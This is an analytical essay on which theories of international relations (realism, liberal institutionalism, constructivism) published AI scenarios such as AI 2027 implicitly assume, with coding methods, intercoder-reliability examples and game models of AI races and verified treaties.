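# Theories of international relations assumed in published AI scenarios

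## What does it mean for an AI scenario to assume a theory of international relations?

International relations theory is the part of political science that tries to explain why states fight, compete and cooperate. AI scenarios, written by researchers, policy analysts or commentators, describe how the coming years might go as developers approach AGI (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people). Most of the well-known scenarios include governments, usually those of the United States and China, and their authors have to decide what those governments do but seldom name a theory in doing so.

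Two invented scenarios both begin with two rival states, each about a year from superintelligence. One state offers the other a treaty under which both would stop training more powerful systems and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres. In the first scenario, the other government refuses because its advisers expect the rival to cheat and expect to lose everything if it does. In the second, the other government accepts, the inspectors arrive, and the treaty is still in force ten years later.

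The technology is identical in both stories. The refusal makes sense only if a promise between states is worthless when nobody can enforce it, while the lasting treaty makes sense only if states keep agreements that serve them, provided they can see what the other side is doing. These are geopolitical premises, meaning claims about how states behave that a scenario relies on, whether or not the author states them. A reader who looks for reasons to believe such a premise will soon find them in one of the established theories of international relations.

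A scenario assumes a theory if its events would be surprising unless the theory, or something close to it, were correct. Its authors may not have studied the theory, and they might reject the label, which is a reader's interpretation unless they supply it themselves. *International Relations Theory* (Hillison, Garcia and deRaismes Combes, 2026), a primer from Marine Corps University Press, sorts most theories into three traditions: realism, liberalism and constructivism. It treats all three as heuristics and warns that a leader who relies on only one will have blind spots. The classic texts predate modern AI, so readers have to infer from each tradition's argument what it would predict about a contest for superintelligence.

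### Realism

Realism starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. A shopkeeper can call the police about a thief, but a government under attack has no one it can count on for help. Kenneth Waltz, who founded structural realism, wrote in 1959 that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". Wendt (1992) quotes this line in *Anarchy is What States Make of it* to dispute what Waltz later built on it.

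In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz used anarchy to explain more of how states behave. He described the international system by its ordering principle, anarchy, and by the distribution of capabilities among states. In his account, states that neglect their defence suffer in competition with others, and socialisation leads the rest to copy what works. The result is self-help, in which each state is responsible for its own security. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced conflict to a human drive for power. Waltz's theory does not depend on that drive, because it holds that the system would push even peaceable governments into rivalry.

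Realists disagree about how much power is enough. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* describes defensive realists as "satisficers", who think that states struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, and offensive realists as "maximizers", who think that states go on until they dominate their surroundings. John Mearsheimer gave offensive realism its first systematic statement in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He began with five assumptions:

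- No authority stands above states.
- Every great power has some capacity to hurt the others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- Survival is the first goal of every great power.
- Great powers act rationally.

Mearsheimer concluded that the safest state is the strongest one, and that great powers will therefore seek hegemony, at least in their own region. Critics can accept that hegemony would be safe and still dispute that states should attempt it. Of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses, four ruined the state that made them: Napoleonic France, Germany twice, and Japan. The United States succeeded in the Western Hemisphere, where its competitors were weak. Defensive realists take such cases as evidence that overreach provokes a coalition and that restraint usually serves states better. Mearsheimer (2026) maintains his position in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*,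 which calls great-power competition endemic to the modern state system. A summary in India's World quotes him as writing that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

Rivalry can arise even between states that both want to keep things as they are. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that the measures one state takes for its own safety can make others less safe and provoke them to respond. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

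Jervis analysed the choice with simple games in which each side either cooperates or defects. The table restates his orders of preference for the AI treaty, from one government's point of view.

| Game | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both comply | We cheat, they comply | Both race | We comply, they cheat |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | We cheat, they comply | Both comply | Both race | We comply, they cheat |
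| Chicken | We cheat, they comply | Both comply | We comply, they cheat | Both race |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once, cheating is the rational choice whatever the other side does. Cooperation is more likely in a Stag Hunt, because both players like mutual compliance best, but it can still fail if they fear being cheated. Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not from Jervis, that mutual compliance is worth 4, successful cheating 3, a race in which both cheat 2, and being cheated 1. A government that maximises its expected payoff will then comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above one half. If being cheated is instead a catastrophe worth −10, the government must be more than 92 per cent sure (12/13) of its rival's compliance, even though it still likes mutual compliance best.

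This is why Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters believed that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Much of the disagreement was about how vulnerable the United States would be, and a government could reason either way about superintelligence.

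Chicken matters for AI because some people expect an unrestrained race to end in loss of control over the systems, which would be a disaster for everyone. On Jervis's analysis, two governments that believe this might try to exploit each other's caution instead of agreeing to stop. Each would have a reason to look committed to racing, so that the other backs down.

He added that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where attack has the advantage, a government has a reason to strike first and can't wait for clear evidence of hostile plans. Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the facts. European leaders in 1914 expected a quick war that would reward the attacker, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

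An offensive realist would expect two states nearing superintelligence to race. The leader would refuse any treaty that meant giving up its lead, and the laggard might turn to theft, sabotage or attack while it still could. A defensive realist's prediction would depend on what the technology does. If each side could protect itself with its own systems, a rough balance might hold. If the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm the other in one move, gaining what the scenario literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a defensive realist would also expect a race, and it would be hard to tell from the plot alone which of the two theories the scenario assumes.

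### Liberal institutionalism

Liberal institutionalists, among them Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, accept that states are self-interested and that no authority stands above them, but deny that conflict follows as often as realists think. They argue that states deal with one another repeatedly, so a state that cheats now risks losing the gains from later cooperation. Game theorists such as Robert Axelrod showed that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move can sustain cooperation between egoists if both care enough about the future. Wendt accepts this result but thinks repeated dealings can also change what states want.

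Institutions make it easier for states to cooperate in a repeated game by defining violations, gathering information about who is complying, and sparing states from negotiating every bargain from scratch. Hillison and colleagues use the example of NATO, whose members pledge mutual defence and also get information, monitoring and a standing military structure through which to work together. An essay in E-International Relations credits Axelrod and Keohane with the point that such regimes reinforce reciprocity between states rather than replace it.

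Jervis, though usually counted among the realists, described two devices that an institutionalist would want in any AI treaty. The first is inspection, which relieves immediate fears and gives warning of danger, though no inspector can guarantee what a government will want in ten years. The second is splitting one large bargain into many small ones, which limits the loss from any single betrayal. In the invented treaty, the governments might first exchange lists of their AI chips, then admit inspectors to a few sites, and only then accept a limit on training.

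The main dispute with realists has been over relative gains. A state concerned with relative gains judges cooperation by whether its rival gains more, while one concerned with absolute gains considers only its own benefit. Suppose a shared research programme gives two countries better medicines but also gives one of them a slightly larger military edge. A government that cares about absolute gains joins, but one that cares about relative gains may stay out. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, took the realist side, arguing that states benefit from acting selfishly in a world where each must rely on itself. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that the debate over relative gains was muddled. They also recalled his forecast that NATO would decline without a Soviet threat. NATO has since survived and added members, which counts against that forecast, although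 a realist can answer that American power kept the alliance going.

Keohane and Martin concluded only that institutions "sometimes matter" and that scholars should find out when. In a later article, *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis narrows the gap between the two schools further. He argues that they disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states want security, and not about how much conflict there is.

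An institutionalist would therefore expect the treaty to be possible between two states nearing superintelligence if inspectors could detect a secret training run in time and both governments expected to go on dealing with each other. The second condition is more fragile, because the threat of retaliation deters a state from cheating only if it expects the other to be able to retaliate, and a state that could win outright with a few months of hidden work might not. A scenario in which the treaty holds has to assume that cheating is slow, visible or unprofitable, as well as something about the nature of states.

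### Constructivism

Realists and institutionalists both take the self-interested state as given, while constructivists ask where its interests came from. Wendt observes that British and Soviet missiles meant different things to the United States, though both could destroy American cities. The difference came from what the United States and each country had come to expect of each other. Constructivists hold that anarchy and the distribution of power do not determine whether two states are friends or enemies.

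Wendt describes a range of possible systems. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, states attend to their own benefit and are indifferent to the security of others, which is roughly the world institutionalists describe. In a cooperative one, each state treats the security of the others as its own responsibility. All of these can exist without a world government, so anarchy does not necessarily lead to self-help. Wendt calls self-help an institution, meaning a stable set of identities and interests that states have produced through their own conduct.

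He explains how this happens with a story about first contact. Two parties with no shared history and no wish for conquest meet. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and each exchange adds to what they expect of one another. If aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as a threat, but if a single ship came and seemed to announce peaceful intentions, people would probably stay watchful while trying to reassure the visitors. If such exchanges are repeated often enough, the two sides settle into roles such as enemy or partner.

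One objection is that a single aggressor can spoil the arrangement, since peaceful states must then arm or perish. Wendt calls this argument compelling, but answers that the damage depends on when the aggressor appears. States can defend the victim together if they already regard their security as shared, but not if they already distrust one another. He also accepts that bad relationships are hard to mend, because a self-help system rewards competition and punishes generosity, and governments are reluctant to give up roles that allies and voters have come to rely on.

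Constructivism alone does not predict whether two states nearing superintelligence will race. That depends on the relationship they have developed and on how each interprets the other's first moves. If one government publicly announces a test pause, that might start a cycle of reassurance, while a secret military programme might start a cycle of distrust. Officials who describe AI as a race for survival help to create the race. This is close to what political scientists call securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Wendt did not dispute that the states of his day lived in a competitive, self-help world, only the realist explanation for it. A scenario full of arms racing can therefore be constructivist if it shows how the states' words and actions created the hostility and leaves open that it could have gone otherwise.

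### Realism as a theory and realism as an attitude

Realism is a theory about how states behave. *Fireside Friday, June 27, 2025 (On the Limits of Realism)* (2025), an essay by a historian, describes realists as claiming that states pursue power and security, that they do so more or less rationally, and that law and custom do little to restrain them. In ordinary speech a realist is someone hard-headed, but a hard-headed person can think this claim is false. The essay also separates explaining from prescribing. Even if states generally act in a certain way, it does not follow that they should, and if every state already maximised its power, there would be little point in urging one to do so. Anyone who uses realist arguments to persuade a government therefore concedes that it could choose differently.

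Hawkish writing is especially easy to misclassify. Structural realists explain how states behave toward one another without looking at their domestic arrangements. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, compares states in this view to black boxes or billiard balls. Structural realists think a democracy and a dictatorship in the same position should behave in much the same way. So an author who argues that the United States must reach superintelligence first because China is authoritarian is not reasoning as a structural realist, who would expect a democratic China to worry Washington too. Hillison and colleagues place the idea that a state's form of government shapes its conduct abroad under liberalism, along with the theory that democracies rarely fight one another.

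Primacy, the policy of keeping the United States clearly stronger than every rival, can rest on different grounds. An offensive realist may favour it because strength is the only protection under anarchy, and a liberal hawk because they trust the United States to use its power well. The difference tends to show in how an author expects the rival to react. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that only a state with guilty intentions could object to it. Jervis cites this to show how officials overlook the security dilemma. They know that their own arms are defensive, assume that the other side knows it too, and take its alarm as proof of aggression. An AI scenario in which an American build-up alarms only aggressors is hawkish, but it omits the security dilemma, one of the central mechanisms of realist theory.

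The labels are imprecise even among specialists. Classical realists did look inside the state, at leaders and human nature. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) counted at least two kinds of structural realism and probably three of offensive realism.

### The kinds of scenario document

An author's premises about states are easier to find in a single narrative than in some other kinds of document, because the author picks every government's move and each move rests on some premise. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is mostly a single narrative, though it divides into two endings. *AI 2040: Plan A* has a longer horizon, and its title presents it as a plan as well as a story.

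A strategy essay argues for a policy and uses claims about rivals to support it, so a reader has to separate what the author expects from what the author wants. One example is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of an AI safety organisation; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

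The premises in a set of alternative futures differ by design. States may cooperate in one future and fight in the next, and the writers claim only that each is worth preparing for. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the most violent future as their theory of international relations. The choice of futures can still be revealing, for example if none of them includes lasting cooperation.

In a tabletop exercise, the designers supply an opening crisis and rules, which contain premises of their own, and participants playing officials or companies decide how to respond. If a team playing China rejects a treaty, that is evidence of what those players believe about China, but weak evidence of what China would do. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the Defense Department, has run exercises of this sort and published studies of AGI and national security. The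 Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, approaches the subject from defence policy. Several other works are by authors in Europe and Canada, whose own governments are not the leading competitors in the contest they describe.

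## How can the assumed theory be identified from the text?

To compare a story, a strategy essay and an exercise, a reader must ask the same questions of each. The seven questions below cover the main points on which the theories disagree, and the table lists the answer to expect under each theory. Both were made for reading AI scenarios, and another reader might word them differently.

| Question | Realism | Liberal institutionalism | Constructivism |
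|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts? | States, each behaving as a single unit | States, working partly through international institutions | States and other groups, whose identities come from their dealings with one another |
| 2. What do states want? | Security, which takes as much power as possible (offensive) or enough to be safe (defensive) | Their own benefit, in wealth as well as security | Whatever their identities and past dealings have led them to want |
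| 3. Do states count gains relatively? | Yes, especially where a rival could turn its gain into a military threat | Usually not | It depends on whether they see each other as enemies or partners |
| 4. What does a technological lead bring? | Safety or dominance (offensive); often alarm and counter-measures (defensive) | Bargaining power, which the leader can use to get a good agreement | It depends on how other states interpret the lead |
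| 5. Does a rival's type of government matter? | No, for structural realists | A little, if it affects how well others can check compliance | Only if the two sides treat it as a reason for friendship or enmity |
| 6. What makes an agreement hold? | The balance of power behind it | Monitoring, repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation | A shared belief that keeping it is right or normal |
| 7. What prevents war? | Deterrence, through a balance of power (defensive) or one state's superior strength (offensive) | Benefits that war would destroy, and institutions that help to settle disputes | States stop thinking of force against each other as an option |

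Several theories can explain the same event, so the answers have to come from what causes events in the text. One way to find a cause is to change a single fact and ask whether the story would still make sense. For example, if the American government in the story would still race against a democratic China, regime type doesn't matter in the scenario. If it would stop racing, the answer to the fifth question is yes.

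The sixth question separates the theories best, because all three allow for agreements but disagree about why states keep them. The fourth is the least reliable, because the answer may reflect the author's beliefs about the technology rather than about states. Many texts leave some questions unanswered, and a coder should record these as unanswered rather than guess from the other answers. A work leans towards a theory if most of the answers it gives fit that theory.

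### The four voices

A claim about states can appear in a scenario as an exercise premise, a player's choice, a forecast or a recommendation. Suppose a think tank runs a tabletop exercise that begins with China stealing an American AI model. The theft is a premise, which the designers chose to start the game and may not think likely. The team playing the White House responds with a cyberattack, which is a player's choice. Afterwards the organisers write that Beijing would probably retaliate, which is a forecast, and that the two governments should set up an emergency line, which is a recommendation. A reader who didn't distinguish between these would conclude that the organisers expect theft, a cyberattack and retaliation, although they forecast only the retaliation.

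An author can consistently forecast a race and recommend cooperation, because the forecast describes what governments will do under present arrangements and the recommendation is to change those arrangements. An institutionalist would expect two states to race if neither could see into the other's data centres, and would recommend inspections for that reason. Readers can infer what the author thinks likely from the forecast and what the author thinks possible from the recommendation. The two conflict only if the recommendation leaves the cause of the race in place. An author who expects a race because anarchy always forces great powers to compete, and who then recommends a treaty, has to explain why that treaty would be an exception.

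A single narrative can mix claims of different strength. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in the preface to *AI 2027* that they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending. This produced the ending in which the race continues. They then added a second branch from roughly the same premises to show "a more hopeful way things could end". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk group, calls the second ending "an exercise in hope" that was never meant to be realistic. A coder should therefore treat the racing ending as a forecast and the hopeful one as a claim about what could happen.

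In a set of alternative futures, the writers fix some conditions in advance, much as exercise designers do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* lists baseline assumptions for its scenario "Plateau", in which a shortage of data limits AI progress. Those assumptions belong in the same category as the premises of an exercise, although the scenario is not played as a game.

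### One chapter, seven questions

The August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027* is a good test because it describes the reasoning of both the American and Chinese governments. AI systems now do most of the research at OpenBrain, an invented American company, and make it 25 times faster. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, and its AIs make research 10 times faster. American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China holds 10 per cent. The White House tightens controls on chip exports and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees to stop leaks. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but their government prefers to widen its lead. Chinese officials approach the American diplomats about a treaty, without success.

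In the scenario, governments make the important decisions, as realists expect, but they are not unified. Hawks and doves argue in Beijing, and the White House worries that voters dislike AI. The White House placates voters with job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on the AI race, so domestic politics affects how the government races more than whether it does.

The chapter is plainly realist on the second and third questions. American officials believe they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop. The Chinese government concludes that small differences in AI capability now will become critical gaps in military capability later. Both sides therefore judge their position relative to the other's, and neither considers whether slower progress would leave it better off in absolute terms.

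The answer to the fourth question is also realist. American defence officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. Realists of either kind would expect a race for such a decisive strategic advantage, so this passage is consistent with both kinds of realism.

The answer to the fifth question is no. China's political system appears in the chapter mainly as a source of efficiency, because central control lets the government direct almost all its computing power to one company. Otherwise the two governments reason alike from different positions, as structural realists would predict.

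The sixth is the hardest to classify. The American diplomats ask how the two countries could monitor and enforce a treaty, as an institutionalist would. They have some grounds for hope, since large data centres are hard to hide and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the treaty fails because the stronger side prefers to keep its lead, not because inspectors could be fooled. The weaker side wants limits because it fears losing. This fits realism best, although an institutionalist could also attribute the refusal to America's hope of winning soon.

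On the seventh question, nuclear deterrence is the only protection against war in the chapter, and officials fear that AI will undermine it. The chapter also contains a security dilemma: new American export controls make China likely to fall further behind, and Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan, where a single company makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips.

The chapter therefore leans realist on six questions, with a reservation about the sixth, and is mixed on the first. It is written as a forecast, but much of what it forecasts is what officials will believe. It says that they must keep developing AI "in their eyes", so Kokotajlo and colleagues need not share the belief. A constructivist could argue that the governments race because their officials have absorbed realist ideas. That reading is possible but weaker, because the chapter traces the officials' fears to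 computing power and research speed. The work also has two endings, so one chapter is not enough to classify it.

### What established methods can add

Political scientists in the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project have classified by theory 9,118 articles published in twelve journals between 1980 and 2018. *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules. Each article gets one of six labels: realist, liberal, Marxist, constructivist, non-paradigmatic (for theories outside those four) or atheoretic. Coders read the abstract, introduction and conclusion and skim the rest, which takes 12 to 15 minutes on average. Two people code each article independently, and a senior coder settles any disagreement.

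Two of the TRIP rules apply directly to AI scenarios. First, coders classify the text and ignore the author's reputation. If the constructivist Wendt argued that the distribution of power affects the chance of war, they would label that article realist. Second, coders classify a theory by its assumptions and causes, not by the events it explains. An article counts as realist only if power or anarchy is the main explanation, so a scenario isn't realist just because it ends in war.

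TRIP coders also record whether an article takes a rival theory seriously. The article must teach the reader something about how the other theory works, so a straw man does not qualify. The American diplomats' discussion of monitoring in the August 2027 chapter would probably qualify, though only just, so a coder could record that the chapter considers institutionalism but then has its governments act otherwise.

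Coders using this scheme might label many scenarios atheoretic, because a scenario tells a story, while a journal article usually says what it is trying to explain and how. The scheme also gives each text only one label, which cannot capture a forecast and a recommendation that assume different theories. The liberal label is a particular problem because it covers both international institutions and domestic government. Maliniak and colleagues put institutionalism there to follow usage in the field and do not claim that the choice is analytically the cleanest. An author who trusts a treaty with China and one who distrusts China because it is authoritarian could both be coded as liberal. The fifth and sixth questions distinguish between these two views.

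The method also works outside journals. *Between the Covers* (Sharman and Weaver, 2013) applied the TRIP variables to 500 books, although these were scholarly works from leading presses. Many scholars have become wary of the labels, however. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) links explanations by power, interests and ideas to realism, liberalism and constructivism, but favours using these explanations without the labels, as sources for narrower theories. The seven answers are therefore worth reporting alongside any overall classification, since a scenario may explain the race by power and the treaty by interests.

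Operational code analysis looks at the beliefs of individuals instead. Nathan Leites developed it at RAND in the early 1950s to study Soviet leaders. George (1967), in *The "Operational Code"*, restated Leites's questions to fit any political leader. Some are philosophical questions about the nature of politics, and the others are about how to choose means for one's goals. The method assumes that a leader's beliefs are present in public speech, as Dyson (2017) states in a profile of Vladimir Putin.

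In *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, Walker, Schafer and Young (1999) measured those beliefs by scoring the verbs in 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton, each at least 1,500 words long. Coders noted whether each verb described the speaker's own side or someone else, then scored it as punishing (−3), threatening (−2), opposing (−1), supporting (+1), promising (+2) or rewarding (+3). From the scores, the researchers calculated, among other things, how hostile each president thought the world was and how cooperative he meant to be. They concluded that Bush was less cooperative and less flexible than Clinton, though the two profiles were otherwise very similar, and that neither president's beliefs changed much in office.

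Scoring a text's verbs for hostility could help with a strategy essay in which one author describes the world and proposes a policy. It suits a scenario less well because the verbs describe invented governments. Each theft or threat by China in *AI 2027* would add to the hostility score, even if the authors included it as a warning, and it is unclear whether "self" would mean the authors or the United States. A hostility score also doesn't identify a theory, because a constructivist who describes how two states became enemies may use as many hostile verbs as a realist who thinks they had no choice.

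A search in October 2026 found no published study that codes AI scenarios by theory of international relations. The closest in method is a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defines AI, how it treats probability, and what social and economic conditions it takes for granted. They found that few papers considered politics or the power of large technology companies. They did not sort the papers by theory, and they excluded essays and narratives that were not peer-reviewed, which are the kind of text considered here. Commentators have also examined the assumptions in single texts. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics,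 in which Chinese leaders change their position once they understand the stakes.

### How far to trust one reader's coding

One reader classified the scenarios in the following sections, except where the text names a source. A stronger design would use two coders and measure how closely they agree. Suppose two coders each mark the same 20 passages from a scenario as realist or not, with these invented results.

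| | Second coder: realist | Second coder: not realist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: realist | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| First coder: not realist | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The coders agree on 16 passages, or 80 per cent, but they would agree on some of them by luck. If the first coder marked 60 per cent of passages as realist at random and the second marked 50 per cent, both would choose "realist" 30 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and both would choose "not realist" 20 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). Chance agreement is therefore 0.5. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

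kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. There is no natural threshold for a good score. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study, uses a common scale that labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) adopts a minimum of 0.7. Its coders scored 0.78 and 0.72, but the invented pair would fall below the minimum.

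A score of 0.6 would be respectable for a judgement as interpretive as naming a theory, but the two coders could still reach different conclusions. In the example, the first coder would report that the scenario leans realist, with 12 passages out of 20, and the second would report that it is evenly divided.

High agreement between two coders doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) warn in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* that researchers often improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold and then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, which can severely bias the results.

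If only one person codes a text, there is no agreement to measure, so nobody can tell how many codes come from the text and how many from the reader's habits. The problem is familiar in political science. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* notes that in the main database of party positions, nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one person, and it reports an experiment on the errors that can result. Mistakes can remain even after two people have coded everything. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), two authors coded 36 documents, settled their disagreements, and then used a language model to look for errors. The model flagged 145 of 1,080 entries, and the authors accepted its answer on 60 of them, almost 6 per cent of all entries.

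Coding by a single reader is least reliable when the reader already knows who wrote the text. A reader who expects a former defence official to think like a realist may favour realism when the evidence is close, as it can be on the sixth question above. The codes would then show a link between background and theory that came from the reader's expectation. A second coder working from copies without the authors' names would be a partial safeguard, since the best-known scenarios are easy to recognise. Without a second coder, the main protection is to cite the passage behind each important code and state whose voice it is in, so that others can check the code and disagree.

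## How much of the rivalry comes from assumptions about technology?

A scenario in which two governments race to superintelligence looks like realism, but its assumptions about states may all be ones an institutionalist would accept. Self-interested governments will race if they expect the winner to be able to disarm everyone else, but they may hold back if they expect the winner to lose control of its own system. These two stories differ in what they assume about the technology. The main difficulty in classifying AI scenarios is that the governments' actions alone don't show whether a race comes from a view of technology or a view of states.

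### A game with one number left open

Suppose two states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or show restraint. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state but doesn't specify how much that state gains by racing alone.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | T | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other state restrains. The expected payoff from restraint is then 3p. If T, the payoff from racing alone, is 2, the game is a Stag Hunt. The expected payoff from racing is 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is better when p is above one half. T might be 2 if a lone racer would struggle to control the technology, so that even the winner would have done better if both had held back.

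If the payoff for racing alone is 4, racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. That is always 1 more than restraint, however much the government trusts its rival. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both states race. Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, and neither government is more aggressive or suspicious than before. Yet a coder might well label a story built on the first game institutionalist and one built on the second realist.

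Inspection can change the result again. Suppose the states sign a treaty while T is 4, and inspectors detect cheating with probability v, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3v. If both comply, each gets 3, so the treaty holds when v is at least one third.

That threshold is low, but it rises with the value of the prize. In general, v must be at least (T − 3)/(T − 1), so inspectors must catch 78 per cent of cheating in time when T is 10, and 98 per cent when T is 100. An author who thinks the prize is control of the world will therefore find almost any inspection regime inadequate, even without any special view of treaties.

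Inspectors also protect the honest state, which gets 1 instead of 0 if the inspectors raise the alarm in time. Given this protection, a state should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is at least (1 − v)/2v. This threshold is 100 per cent when v is one third, 50 per cent when v is one half, and 12.5 per cent when v is 0.8. Good inspection can therefore replace much of the trust a state would otherwise need, and the verification design of *AI 2040: Plan A* is in effect an attempt to raise v.

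### Which numbers describe technology, and which describe states?

Most of the numbers in the game mix the two.

| Number | What it assumes about technology | What it assumes about states |
|---|---|---|
| T, racing alone | How large and lasting the lead is, and whether the racer can control its system | What a winner would do with the lead, and how much it values dominance |
| 0, restraint against a racer | Whether the loser can still defend itself | Whether the winner would exploit its weakness |
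| 1, mutual racing | How likely rushed work is to end in disaster | How likely rivalry is to end in war |
| 3, mutual restraint | How much good slower AI development can do | Whether the two would share the benefits |
| p, chance the other restrains | Nothing directly | What each government believes about the other |
| v, chance of timely detection | How slow and visible a secret project is | Whether governments admit inspectors and act on their reports |

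Views about states can outweigh views about technology. In the Stag Hunt, where T is 2, suppose each government cares about relative gains and so subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5, and racing alone is worth 2. Against a racer, restraint is worth −1 and racing 0.5. Each government now does better by racing whatever its rival does, although the technology has not changed. This happens once a government subtracts more than a third of its rival's payoff.

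Concern for the other side can, conversely, remove the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose T is 4 and each government adds half of the other's payoff to its own, as states might in the cooperative system that Wendt described. Mutual restraint is then worth 4.5 to each government, compared with 4 for racing alone. Restraint is also better against a racer, by 2 to 1.5. The dilemma disappears once each government adds more than one third of the other's payoff, the same tipping point as before.

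A coder learns most about a scenario's theory of international relations when its governments act differently from how the technology alone would lead them to act. Governments that race for a modest prize must care about relative gains or deeply distrust each other, whereas almost any theory might predict a race for control of the world.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The assumption that raises T most is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. The usual argument starts with AI systems that take over AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so a small lead widens until the leader has superintelligence and its rivals do not. The leader then turns superintelligence into military power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways analysts fear superintelligence could neutralise a rival's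 nuclear deterrent: finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, and building a missile defence that lets nothing through.

Each of these steps is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Sceptics such as Paul Scharre of CNAS point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they add to a state's power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes differing views on whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors.

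A lead might also become decisive through the economy. RAND researchers simulated competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converged under some conditions, but under others the gap grew too large to close. Scenario writers cannot use the simulations to choose between these assumptions, because many of the key factors remain deeply uncertain.

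The belief that AI could give one state a decisive advantage can cause trouble even if such an advantage is impossible, much as the belief that attackers had the advantage did in 1914. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state that expected to lose everything would attack first. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might fail, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very fast.

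### The same states in different games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), generalizes the worked game. Two countries each choose a careful or a faster, riskier way of developing AGI. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either rushes, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the danger. If only one rushes, the careful country has a probability x, less than one half, of succeeding first.

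Rushing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less than c, mutual caution is also stable, and the game is a coordination problem. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the extra chance of winning is worth 2. The countries then face a Prisoner's Dilemma if the danger, c, is 1, and a coordination problem if it is 3.

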